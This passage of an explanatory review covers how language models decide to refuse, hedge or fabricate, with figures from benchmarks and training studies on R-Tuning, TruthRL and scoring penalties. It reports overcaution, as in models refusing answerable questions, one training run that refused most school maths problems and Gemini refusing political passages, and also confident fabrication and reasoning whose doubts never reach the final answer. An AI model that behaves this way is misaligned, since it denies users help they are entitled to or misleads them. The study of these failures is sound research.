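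When Nguyen and colleagues disabled the components that favour answering, the models answered more often, with 31.7% of decisions switching from refusing to answering and only 3.4% switching the other way. This result doesn't fit a simple contest between two forces. Their explanation is that these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Disabling them lowered the AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen components.

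The models did not fully use that information when choosing whether to answer. A small neural network that read only the identified components was right about whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. It also cut needless refusals from 32% to 13%. An identical network that read randomly chosen components was right in only 69% of cases, so training an extra classifier does not by itself explain the improvement.

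All of this concerns questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about the stationmaster's name.

### Invented names and obscure details

The name-recognition account makes a prediction that differs from what we would see if refusals tracked factual risk:

| Question | Is the name familiar? | Does the model have the fact? | Predicted response |
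|---|---|---|---|
| **Main fact about a famous person** | Yes | Yes | Correct answer |
| **Any fact about an invented person** | No | No | Refusal |
| **Any fact about an obscure real person** | No | No | Refusal |
| **Obscure detail about a famous person** | Yes | No | Fabrication |

The model would almost always be wrong in the last three rows, so if its refusals tracked the risk of error, they would be common in all three. But the account predicts that refusals will be rare in the last row.

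Results for Gemma-4-12B agree with the first three rows. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) describes a test in which the model received each question about an athlete five times. It refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure real ones and seven of the 42 well-known ones. Its refusals depended on whether the name was familiar, and whether the athlete existed made little difference.

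*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the last row. Its benchmark includes 350 short questions, including 50 each about made-up artworks, real but little-known artworks, made-up research papers and real papers with fewer than 50 citations. The questions about made-up and real items used the same templates and covered details such as an artwork's dimensions or who wrote a paper.

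In both fields, the models were more likely to refuse questions about the made-up items than about the real ones, for which they more often fabricated answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model's training data contains some information about a little-known work, which encourages the model to guess even though it is too little to supply the answer.

The result matches the account's prediction, but it is not a clean test. The researchers did not measure whether the models recognised each work, and Gemma-4-12B treated obscure real athletes much like invented ones. A title such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" may also sound made up. Part of the gap could reflect a real difference in risk, since guesses are occasionally right about real works but never about invented ones.

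An unfamiliar name doesn't always lead a model to refuse. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports a test that asked four models for 15 kinds of fact about invented subjects. Any answer was wrong, but the models fabricated answers far more often for some kinds of fact than for others.

The proposed explanation is that, for some kinds of fact, a single linear formula can turn the model's activations for almost any subject into those for a plausible answer. The better such a formula worked for a kind of fact, the more the models fabricated, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. In PhantomBench, fabrication also depended on what the question asked for.

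Some models rarely refuse, but they still have the recognition signal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* examined 2,520 answers about athletes from Bielik, a family of Polish models, and found two refusals and one hedge. The models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes even though their activations separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly. A recognition signal prevents fabrication only if the model has also learned to refuse when recognition is weak.

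### Short questions and long requests

The main part of HalluHard uses long, open-ended requests about law, research, medicine and programming. One is about how survival analysis, a family of statistical methods, handles incomplete observations. After the first response, another model generates two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge checks whether the source exists and supports the claim.

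The models refused much less often on these requests than on the short questions. Without web search, the average failure rate on the check was 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. With web search, the rates were 30% and 38%. Each average combines the share of failed claims in three fields with the share of programming responses that contained an error. These rates cannot be compared with fabrication rates on the short questions, because the judge leaves out any statement in which the model admits uncertainty.

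Models may refuse long requests less often because these requests rarely depend on a single fact. A model can say a good deal about survival analysis, for example, so there is little reason to refuse an entire request on the topic. The gaps in its knowledge appear later, when it has to supply a particular finding and a source for it.

The errors on research questions fit this explanation. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 75.3% of claims failed the check, but the reference itself was wrong in only 28.1%. This means that in about 47% of claims, the model cited a real source that did not fully support the claim. The same calculation gives about 45% for Opus 4.5. Some of these failures are minor, since the judge rejects a claim if any part of it lacks support. Fan and colleagues point out that paper titles recur all over the web, while a paper's detailed contents often appear only in its full text.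 A model can therefore easily learn a paper's title without learning its findings.

### Whether reasoning helps

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they respond. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that this often makes models less likely to abstain when they lack an answer, even though the extra reasoning should help them detect this. Their benchmark combines 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark counts any response that avoids a definite answer as abstention, including one that expresses uncertainty, so its measure is broader than strict refusal.

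Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. A version of DeepSeek R1 was trained from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 was trained from Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models withheld a definite answer 24% less often when they should have. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

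Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems. It became less likely to decline unanswerable problems in one set, and no more likely to in another. The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer, and sometimes the models filled a gap in the problem with a made-up number.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated what happens to those doubts. They gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems that had become unsolvable, for instance because a key fact was missing, and told the models in the prompt to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The share of problems on which the models did so ranged from 17% for a version of R1 built on Llama 8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B. Some of the remaining responses were fabrications, such as a total that included a $9.99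 handling charge absent from the problem. In others, the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs that the models had detected the flaw by training probes on their activations to separate solvable from unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept repeating the same reasoning, at least one interruption produced a correct "I don't know".

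This evidence does not fully support the title's claim that the models "err knowingly". The probes may have picked up traces of the editing that made a problem unsolvable. In another test, the researchers asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

Their attempted remedy is more persuasive. It monitors the model's activations for signs that a problem is unsolvable and intervenes to encourage a refusal. On the Llama-based model, correct refusals rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell only from 62% to 61%. A general increase in caution would probably have reduced that accuracy more, so the activations did contain information that was not used in the model's normal responses.

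On HalluHard's short questions, GPT-5.2 refused more often with reasoning switched on, especially when asked about little-known works. Some of the extra refusals about those works may have withheld correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the opposite trend.

| Study | Comparison | Questions | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kirichenko and colleagues** | R1 on Llama 70B and s1.1, each against its original model | No definite answer | Fewer refusals |
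| **Kirichenko and colleagues** | s1.1 with more room to reason | Mathematics with missing information | No gain or fewer refusals |
| **Kirichenko and colleagues** | OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings | Mathematics and science, some with missing information | Mixed |
| **Fan and colleagues** | GPT-5.2 with reasoning on or off | Little-known and made-up things | More refusals |
| **Fan and colleagues** | DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on or off | Little-known and made-up things | Fewer refusals |

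Differences between the tasks explain some of the conflict. When a problem is missing a number, a model can make it solvable by assuming a value, and longer reasoning gives it more opportunities to do so. Reasoning can't produce the dimensions of an obscure painting, though it may reveal that the model is guessing.

But the task can't explain why GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved in opposite directions on the same questions. That difference must come from the models, most likely from their training. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct final answers teaches a model to give definite answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that more effective reasoning makes a model better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. Neither study varied the two models' training, and both models date from December 2025, so it remains unclear which pattern current models follow.

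### A familiar subject and a missing detail

A model's familiarity with a name is a reasonable clue to the risk of error, because a name that appears often in the training text usually appears alongside facts about the person. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how widely language models recognise different groups of names. Refusals were common for groups that few models recognised and close to zero for groups that nearly all models recognised. But some models never refused and wrote a confident biography for every name.

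Like the hypothetical model that refused only history questions, a model that relies on familiarity can score well and still miss a whole class of errors. Suppose it receives 1,000 questions, half about subjects it recognises and half about subjects it doesn't. It refuses all 500 unfamiliar questions, 450 of which it would have got wrong. It answers all 500 familiar questions, getting 400 about main facts right and 100 about obscure details wrong.

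The model's Refusal Index is about 0.89, yet it gives all 100 wrong answers firmly and doesn't distinguish the obscure details from the main facts.

Real models have this weakness to varying degrees. In the Bielik family, even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, carried a clear signal of which athletes were familiar, but it often added false details when it wrote about them. The larger models, with up to 11 billion parameters, added far fewer. Recognising a subject is a separate ability from describing it accurately, which required a larger model in this family.

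*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models had to choose between two scientists. Their errors came from particular associations, for example between a scientist and an institution or award, rather than from fame alone. A GPT model at its high reasoning setting chose wrongly in 8% of cases when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and in 14% when he or she was not. The Karpathy answer looks like an error of association too, since it linked a deep learning researcher to a famous deep learning paper.

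To refuse the Karpathy question for the right reason, a model would need a signal about the link between the person and the paper. Name recognition can't provide this signal, because it is equally strong whether the user asks for Karpathy's profession or the title of his least-known paper. The direction that separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones may be a weak version of such a signal.

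## How training and scoring set the point at which a model declines

Even with a signal of risk, a model needs a threshold for how much risk to accept before it refuses. An answer with a 60% chance of being right may be good enough for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose. Training largely sets this threshold, and test scores influence how developers train. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess too much because the usual ways of training and scoring them reward guessing. A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments. Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI.

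### Errors that begin in pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if the text contains none. They compare writing with a related task, judging whether a given text is valid. Half the examples in this task are valid texts and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do it by accepting the texts to which it gives a high enough probability. The theorem links the two tasks:

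error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model writes the texts it accepts and how often they occur in its training text. Both subtracted terms are usually small. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So a pretrained model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones.

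A second result estimates how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This relies on an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared. The result assumes that facts follow no pattern, and it does not cover every fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out that models are notorious for making up references, even though the details of publications usually appear many times. They suggest that neural networks store such lists poorly.

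However, a finished chatbot doesn't have to fabricate. A program with a fixed database of answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make anything up. It would imitate ordinary text badly, so δ would be large, but later training can aim for something other than imitation. The rest of the argument is about why that training has not removed the errors.

### When a guess pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Under that rule, an answer with a 1% chance of being right is worth more on average than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for errors. Let *t* be the confidence below which a model should refuse. A correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0, and an error −*t*/(1 − *t*). If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

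*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero, the score for refusing, exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should refuse. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to *t* = 0. AA-Omniscience has a penalty of one point, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

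In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten of the best-known tests of language models, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses out of 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show how much this can matter. Kalai and colleagues asked both models the SimpleQA questions, first as written and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

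| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini, plain question** | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| **GPT-5-mini, plain question** | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| **o4-mini, told to guess** | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| **GPT-5-mini, told to guess** | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from refusing rather than from knowing less.

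Telling a model to guess also gives a rough estimate of how accurate it would be on the questions it refuses. GPT-5-mini gained 5.8 points of accuracy by answering almost all of the 63.2% of questions it had refused, which suggests it would get only about 9% of them right. It was right on 43% of the questions it had chosen to answer. By the formulas of Pan and colleagues, these totals imply a Refusal Index of about 0.6, higher than that of any of the 16 models they tested. Both estimates assume that the instruction to guess did not change the model's answers to the other questions.

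### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, because a model would otherwise have to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be. With the rule stated, the same model can answer when unsure if errors carry no penalty, and refuse if the penalty is high.

In one experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered SimpleQA questions after being told the penalty for a wrong answer. Stating a penalty of one point raised GPT-5's average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models refused more often as the stated penalty rose, but still far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below the zero they would have got by refusing every question.

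The main experiment added a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and refused if they did not. Without a stated scoring rule, this reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, by 13 points for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring rule was stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds, because there the model picked the better answer when its two answers disagreed, instead of refusing.

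### Moving the threshold without improving the ranking

A penalty for wrong answers sets how confident a model should be before it answers, but doesn't help it identify which questions it is more likely to get wrong. The well-calibrated model in Yona and colleagues' example is 60% confident in every answer. It should answer everything when the confidence threshold *t* is 0.5 and refuse everything when *t* is 0.75, but it ranks the questions equally poorly in both cases. Consistent with this, Pan and colleagues found that cautious prompts barely changed the Refusal Index of most models.

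Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) run a more detailed test in *I-CALM*. They prompt the model to state its confidence, tell it the rewards (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and +0.4 for "I don't know") and give it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With those rewards, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the model's chance of being correct is above 70%. After each refusal, they prompt the model again for its best guess. The table compares this method with asking a plain question and with simply permitting the model to say "I don't know", using PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects.

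| | Plain question | Permission to refuse | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | 53.3% wrong, 97% answered | 22.0% wrong, 29% answered | 35.5% wrong, 56% answered |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 44.4% wrong, 99.9% answered | 32.5% wrong, 70% answered | 32.2% wrong, 71% answered |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 68.3% wrong, 96% answered | 12.1% wrong, 0.2% answered | 51.5% wrong, 45% answered |

I-CALM reduced the error rate among answered questions for all three models, but the models left between 29% and 55% of the questions unanswered. They declined between 12% and 20% of the questions they would have got right.

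Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simpler method that ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and withholds the lowest. They set the cut-off so that both methods answered the same number of questions. On their measure of how well refusals pick out errors, I-CALM was 28.7% better on average. That average depends heavily on Llama, for which I-CALM was 78% better. It was 16% better for Gemini and 8% worse for GPT-5 mini.

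The measure is the share of questions the model refuses among those it would get wrong, minus the share it refuses among those it would get right. This difference can change when only the threshold for refusing moves, whereas the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The published figures for GPT-5 mini are enough to estimate the AUROC if we assume that the model's tendency to refuse follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each group of questions.

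| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Errors refused | Correct answers kept | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced rewards, no principles** | 48% | 90% | 0.81 |
| **Penalty for errors raised from 1 to 100** | 47% | 91% | 0.81 |
| **Reward for correct answers raised from 1 to 100** | 40% | 94% | 0.82 |
| **Reward for refusing raised from 0.4 to 40** | 78% | 68% | 0.81 |
| **Original rewards plus the five principles** | 64% | 81% | 0.81 |

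The share of errors refused ranges from 40% to 78%, while the estimated AUROC hardly changes. The rewards and principles seem to have changed how readily this model refused, but not how well it chose what to refuse.

GPT-5 mini's refusals did not match the announced rewards and penalties either. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only above 99.4% confidence, yet the model refused no more of the questions it would have got wrong than before. With a reward of 40 for refusing, refusing always scores higher, but the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. Mentioning a large reward for refusing may work mainly as a hint to be cautious. If so, it is another way the prompt's form affects refusals.

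### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also change the model itself by training it on examples of refusals. The difficulty is choosing which questions to use, because the right ones depend on what the particular model knows. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced an influential method:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set that comes with an answer key.
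2. Label each question "certain" if the model's answer matches the key and "uncertain" if it does not.
3. Write a target response for each question. The main version gives the correct answer from the key, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant replaces the answers to uncertain questions with a refusal.
4. Train the model to produce these responses.

The main version trains the model to hedge, while a variant trains it to refuse. Later researchers mostly adopted the refusals. Another variant labels questions without an answer key. It samples ten answers to each question and marks the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as uncertain.

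After the training, the three small LLaMA models tested declined 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, up from at most 28% before. But one of the three question sets, NEC, consists of questions about invented words, as *Stick to What You Know* (2026) explains. A model can detect an odd word without estimating its own chance of being right, which weakens the evidence that refusals track the risk of error. On ordinary questions, the method had a mixed effect on average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On short factual questions about subjects absent from training, LLaMA-13B scored 77 with the method and 64 with ordinary training, but LLaMA-7B scored 75 with the method and 78 with ordinary training.

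The labels are also noisy. A model may get a question right by luck, or know the answer but fail because of the format. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) try to filter out such cases. They ask a model 10,000 trivia questions and train a probe on its activations to separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. They then apply the probe to new questions, keep the 25% that it classifies most clearly, and train the model to answer or refuse them accordingly.

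On Llama-3-8B, this raised a combined score for answering known questions and refusing unknown ones from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1. The gain was about five points on three question sets from other sources, but on Qwen3-8B it was at most three points on any set. Filtering removes doubtful labels, but also the borderline questions a model most needs to practice on. And if the probe relies on a question's subject or how famous a name is, training will teach the model the same shortcut.

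### What the labels can teach

Even with accurate labels, a model can learn when to refuse without learning about its own knowledge, because training rewards any cue that predicts the label. If a model is much weaker in history than in science, refusing history questions is an easy way to match the labels. Seo and colleagues found that a small classifier could predict a model's errors from the question alone, which shows that such cues are often available.

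A model can also learn to refuse based on the format of the prompt. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had evidently tied refusal to the instruction rather than to whether the question could be answered.

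The labelling also gives the same target to a question nobody can answer and one that this particular model can't. "I don't know" would be the target both for who will win an election in 2050 and for the name of a stationmaster in 1890. A model can learn to decline the election question from its wording alone. Users who get the same response to both questions also don't learn that they could look up the stationmaster but not the election result. And the stationmaster label becomes wrong if a developer reuses the data to train a model that knows the name.

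When the evidence is partial, a model limited to firm answers and refusals cannot offer a reasonable guess. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) tested this with questions about videos, some of which contained only clues to the answer. After training on refusals, a model with 2 billion parameters refused 84.6% of the questions it could have answered with a guess, and its refusal rate on fully answerable questions rose from 0.6% to 10.7%. Training that included guesses as targets reduced these figures to 47.1% and 7.1%.

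The order of training can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, models that learned safety-based refusals before knowledge-based ones lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Models trained in the reverse order largely avoided these losses.

### Rewarding refusals during training

Reinforcement learning trains a model without fixed labels. The model produces several responses to a question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error, so a refusal earns more than the average reward whenever wrong responses outnumber right ones. This is the rule for *t* = 0.5, applied to the model's current success rate on each question.

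Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped refusing when trained with a reward that treated refusals as errors. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing, which moves the break-even point, the probability of being correct at which answering and refusing have the same expected reward. The table shows the results on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents.

| Reward for refusing | Answering pays above | Refused | Wrong | Right |
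|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−0.5** | 25% confidence | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| **0** | 50% confidence | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| **0.5** | 75% confidence | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

Refusals rise with the reward, as the theory predicts, but the model also loses more correct answers for each error it avoids. Going from the first row to the second reduces errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1 points. Going from the second to the third reduces errors by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points.

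The model also seems to have ranked questions fairly well by its risk of error. The version that almost never refused got 60.3% of questions right. The version with a neutral reward refused 24% of questions, but its accuracy was only 3.7 points lower. Refusing that many at random should have lowered it by about 14 points. The comparison is only approximate because the two versions come from separate training runs and Wei and colleagues did not use a forced-answer pass.

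Wei and colleagues also trained a model with their own form of R-Tuning, in which they sampled 256 answers to each question and used "I don't know" as the target if all of them were wrong. They trained this model and the TruthRL model only on CRAG, then tested both on school mathematics problems. The R-Tuning model refused 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, although the original model had got 83.0% right. The TruthRL model refused 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

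This looks like a refusal habit that spread to easy questions, but R-Tuning may instead have made the model worse at answering them. Ordinary training on the CRAG answers, with no refusals, reduced accuracy on the same problems to 16.3%. If R-Tuning did similar damage, most of the model's refusals would have prevented errors that its training had introduced.

### Objections to the incentive account

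The survey of benchmarks shows how tests score refusals, but it doesn't show that the scores determine how developers train models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations don't directly cause fabrication but set the wrong incentives. The TruthRL results support the narrower claim that right-or-wrong rewards during training suppress refusals. It is less clear how strongly public leaderboards shape those rewards. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its refusals lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so a developer can resist the incentive. Users also tend to dislike refusals, which gives developers a reason to discourage them regardless of test scores.

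The account also does not explain why models decline easy questions, only why they guess too much. In Ling and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning made two small Gemma models choose "Unknown" more often, the opposite of what pressure to guess would produce.

Kalai and colleagues argue that even larger models with better search tools will still need to refuse some questions, because searches sometimes fail and some questions have no available answer. They add that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess in those cases.

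Incentives also can't make a model act on information it lacks. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the wrong answers of two small open models into two groups. In the first, the model relied heavily on its associations with the subject, as when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. In the second, the answer had little to do with the subject. To sort the answers, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed.

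On LLaMA-3-8B, methods for detecting errors separated the second group of errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 for the first group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After refusal training, the model refused 82% of the questions that had produced errors in the second group, but only 33% of those in the first. The first group made up 16% of the errors, but these were concentrated among well-known people, who are probably the ones users ask about most. A harsher penalty could stop these errors only by making the model also refuse many questions about the same people that it would have answered correctly.

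Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Users rarely state how bad an error would be for them, so a model that follows a stated threshold well may still misjudge an ordinary question. A score with only three outcomes also counts every error as equally bad and has no category for an answer that begins "I would guess".

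## Whether hedges and refusals in everyday chatbots follow accuracy

A model that begins with "I would guess" still gives the user an answer, along with a reason to check it. That reason is good only if the model hedges more often when it is likely to be wrong. Like refusals, hedges can depend on form, for example if a model adds "please consult a doctor" to every answer that mentions a medicine.

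### Comparing a hedge with the model's uncertainty and with the facts

Hedges can match the model's own uncertainty, the accuracy of its answers, both or neither. To measure the uncertainty, researchers ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Yona and colleagues call a response faithful if its wording matches this agreement. Their measure combines two quantities:

- Confidence is the share of the repeated answers that do not contradict the answer in the response. "1961" and "I think he was born in 1961" agree about Barack Obama's birth, because only the content matters.
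- Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to the answer being true, judging only by how the response words it. Another language model estimates this.

Faithfulness is 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|, averaged over the claims in the response. A score of 1 means the wording matches the model's confidence exactly.

Testing hedges against accuracy means using an answer key to check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than firm ones. In the invented example below, a model's hedges are perfectly faithful but fail this second test.

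| | Repeated answers that agree | Wording | Faithfulness | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question 1** | 100% | Firm, sounds 100% certain | 1 | Right |
| **Question 2** | 100% | Firm, sounds 100% certain | 1 | Wrong |
| **Question 3** | 60% | "I think", sounds 60% certain | 1 | Right |
| **Question 4** | 60% | "I think", sounds 60% certain | 1 | Wrong |

Half of the firm answers and half of the hedged ones are wrong, so the hedges don't help the user decide what to check. Question 2 could involve a strong but false association, such as Obama with Chicago, that leads a model to give the same wrong birthplace every time.

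Real models do better than this because their repeated answers tend to agree more when they are right. Yona and colleagues cite results for semantic entropy, a measure of how widely repeated answers differ in meaning. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. We could expect perfectly faithful hedges to do roughly this well at best on the same questions, since they only express how much the model's repeated answers agree.

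A model can also fail in the opposite way, by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Its hedged answers would probably be wrong more often than its firm ones, even though the hedges don't depend on its uncertainty about the particular question. Yona and colleagues warn that training could produce this habit, which is the form hypothesis applied to hedges.

Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of the faithfulness measure that weights every level of confidence equally. Without this weighting, a model that was confident in most of its answers could score well by always sounding certain. They treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence and conclude that the two are weakly aligned in these models.

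Even these scores may overstate the link between wording and confidence. If confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model whose every answer sounds completely certain scores 0.5, one whose every answer sounds 90% certain scores 0.59, and one whose every answer sounds 50% certain scores 0.75. A model can therefore score between 0.5 and 0.7 with no link at all between its wording and its confidence.

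### Hallucination as confident error

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues proposed that developers should aim for faithful hedges as well as fewer errors. In their example, a model answers 100 questions and is 60% confident in every answer. If it can't hedge, it must either give 40 firm wrong answers or withhold 60 right ones. Hedging lets it give all 100 answers while signaling that many are wrong. Their definition of hallucination excludes the 40 hedged errors.

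The proposal matters most if models cannot learn to refuse only the questions they would get wrong. Yona and colleagues give several reasons to think they can't. In their simulation, the loss of correct answers to refusals becomes negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, well above the score of any method they found for questions that depend on knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of SimpleQA questions, most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while those with fewer errors refused far more. Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training taught models to confess to intentional safety violations but did not carry over to factual errors.

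This evidence shows that refusing well is hard, but not that it is impossible. The models in the SimpleQA Verified comparison date from 2025, and Gemini 4 Carbon has since combined high accuracy with few errors on AA-Omniscience, a different test. Yona and colleagues cite proofs that no computable model can learn every fact, but these don't rule out a model that avoids errors by refusing, as the fixed database does in Kalai and colleagues' argument.

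One objection is that models may already contain a good signal of truth, and that researchers should look for it instead of settling for hedges. Yona and colleagues doubt that a single signal covers the huge number of obscure facts. Nguyen and colleagues' results give the objection some support, because a small network that read a model's internal components chose between answering and refusing better than the model did. But nobody could answer their questions from the information given, and obscure facts may be harder.

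Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be limited to one date or one line of code, and that their proposal doesn't apply to creative work. They also reject the suggestion that the proposal would distract developers from adding knowledge to models, arguing that companies already have strong reasons to add it. They see more knowledge as the only remedy for errors a model makes with full confidence, which even perfectly faithful hedging would leave in place.

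Under the new definition, a developer can also reduce the number of hallucinations without making any answer more accurate. Adding "I think" to every response could turn all of a model's confident errors into hedged ones. Yona and colleagues explicitly reject such blanket hedging, but because it is possible, a falling hallucination rate on their definition is good news only if the developer also shows which answers the model hedges.

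Training a model to hedge well is also hard. Yona and colleagues point to evidence that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes it more overconfident. A useful hedge should also reflect the reason for the doubt, such as "It depends on what you meant" for an ambiguous question or "I do not recall" for a gap in knowledge. A model can't choose between these hedges from a single confidence score.

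### Warnings triggered by a topic

Some warnings depend on the topic of a question instead of the model's uncertainty. Suppose a chatbot gets 30% of 500 medical questions and 10% of 500 other questions wrong, and adds a disclaimer to every medical answer but only to those. The disclaimer then appears on 75% of the wrong answers and 44% of the right ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.66.

The same disclaimer appears on all 150 wrong medical answers and all 350 right ones, so users can't use it to tell them apart. It looks moderately informative because it separates medical questions from others, but users already knew which questions were medical. If the company removed it, users would lose a general reminder to be careful but no information about which medical answers to doubt.

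The risk of error can vary a lot within medicine. A study in *BMJ Open* put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI. According to LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. A warning on every health answer would not reflect this difference. One based on how serious the topic sounded could even appear more often on answers about cancer than on those about nutrition, where the chatbots did worse.

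Political topics have triggered a warning from Google's Gemini. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools passages from news articles and asked them to identify the source. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the centre's report in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes Gemini declining when a passage seemed political. Gemini gave a stock reply that it could not help with elections and political figures, and added, "I can make mistakes sometimes".

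The task was to find an article, which is not obviously harder for politics than for sport. The refusals probably prevented errors, but only because Gemini was bad at the whole task. It gave only one completely correct answer in the test, so refusing the sports passages would have prevented errors at about the same rate.

### Six audits of chatbots in use

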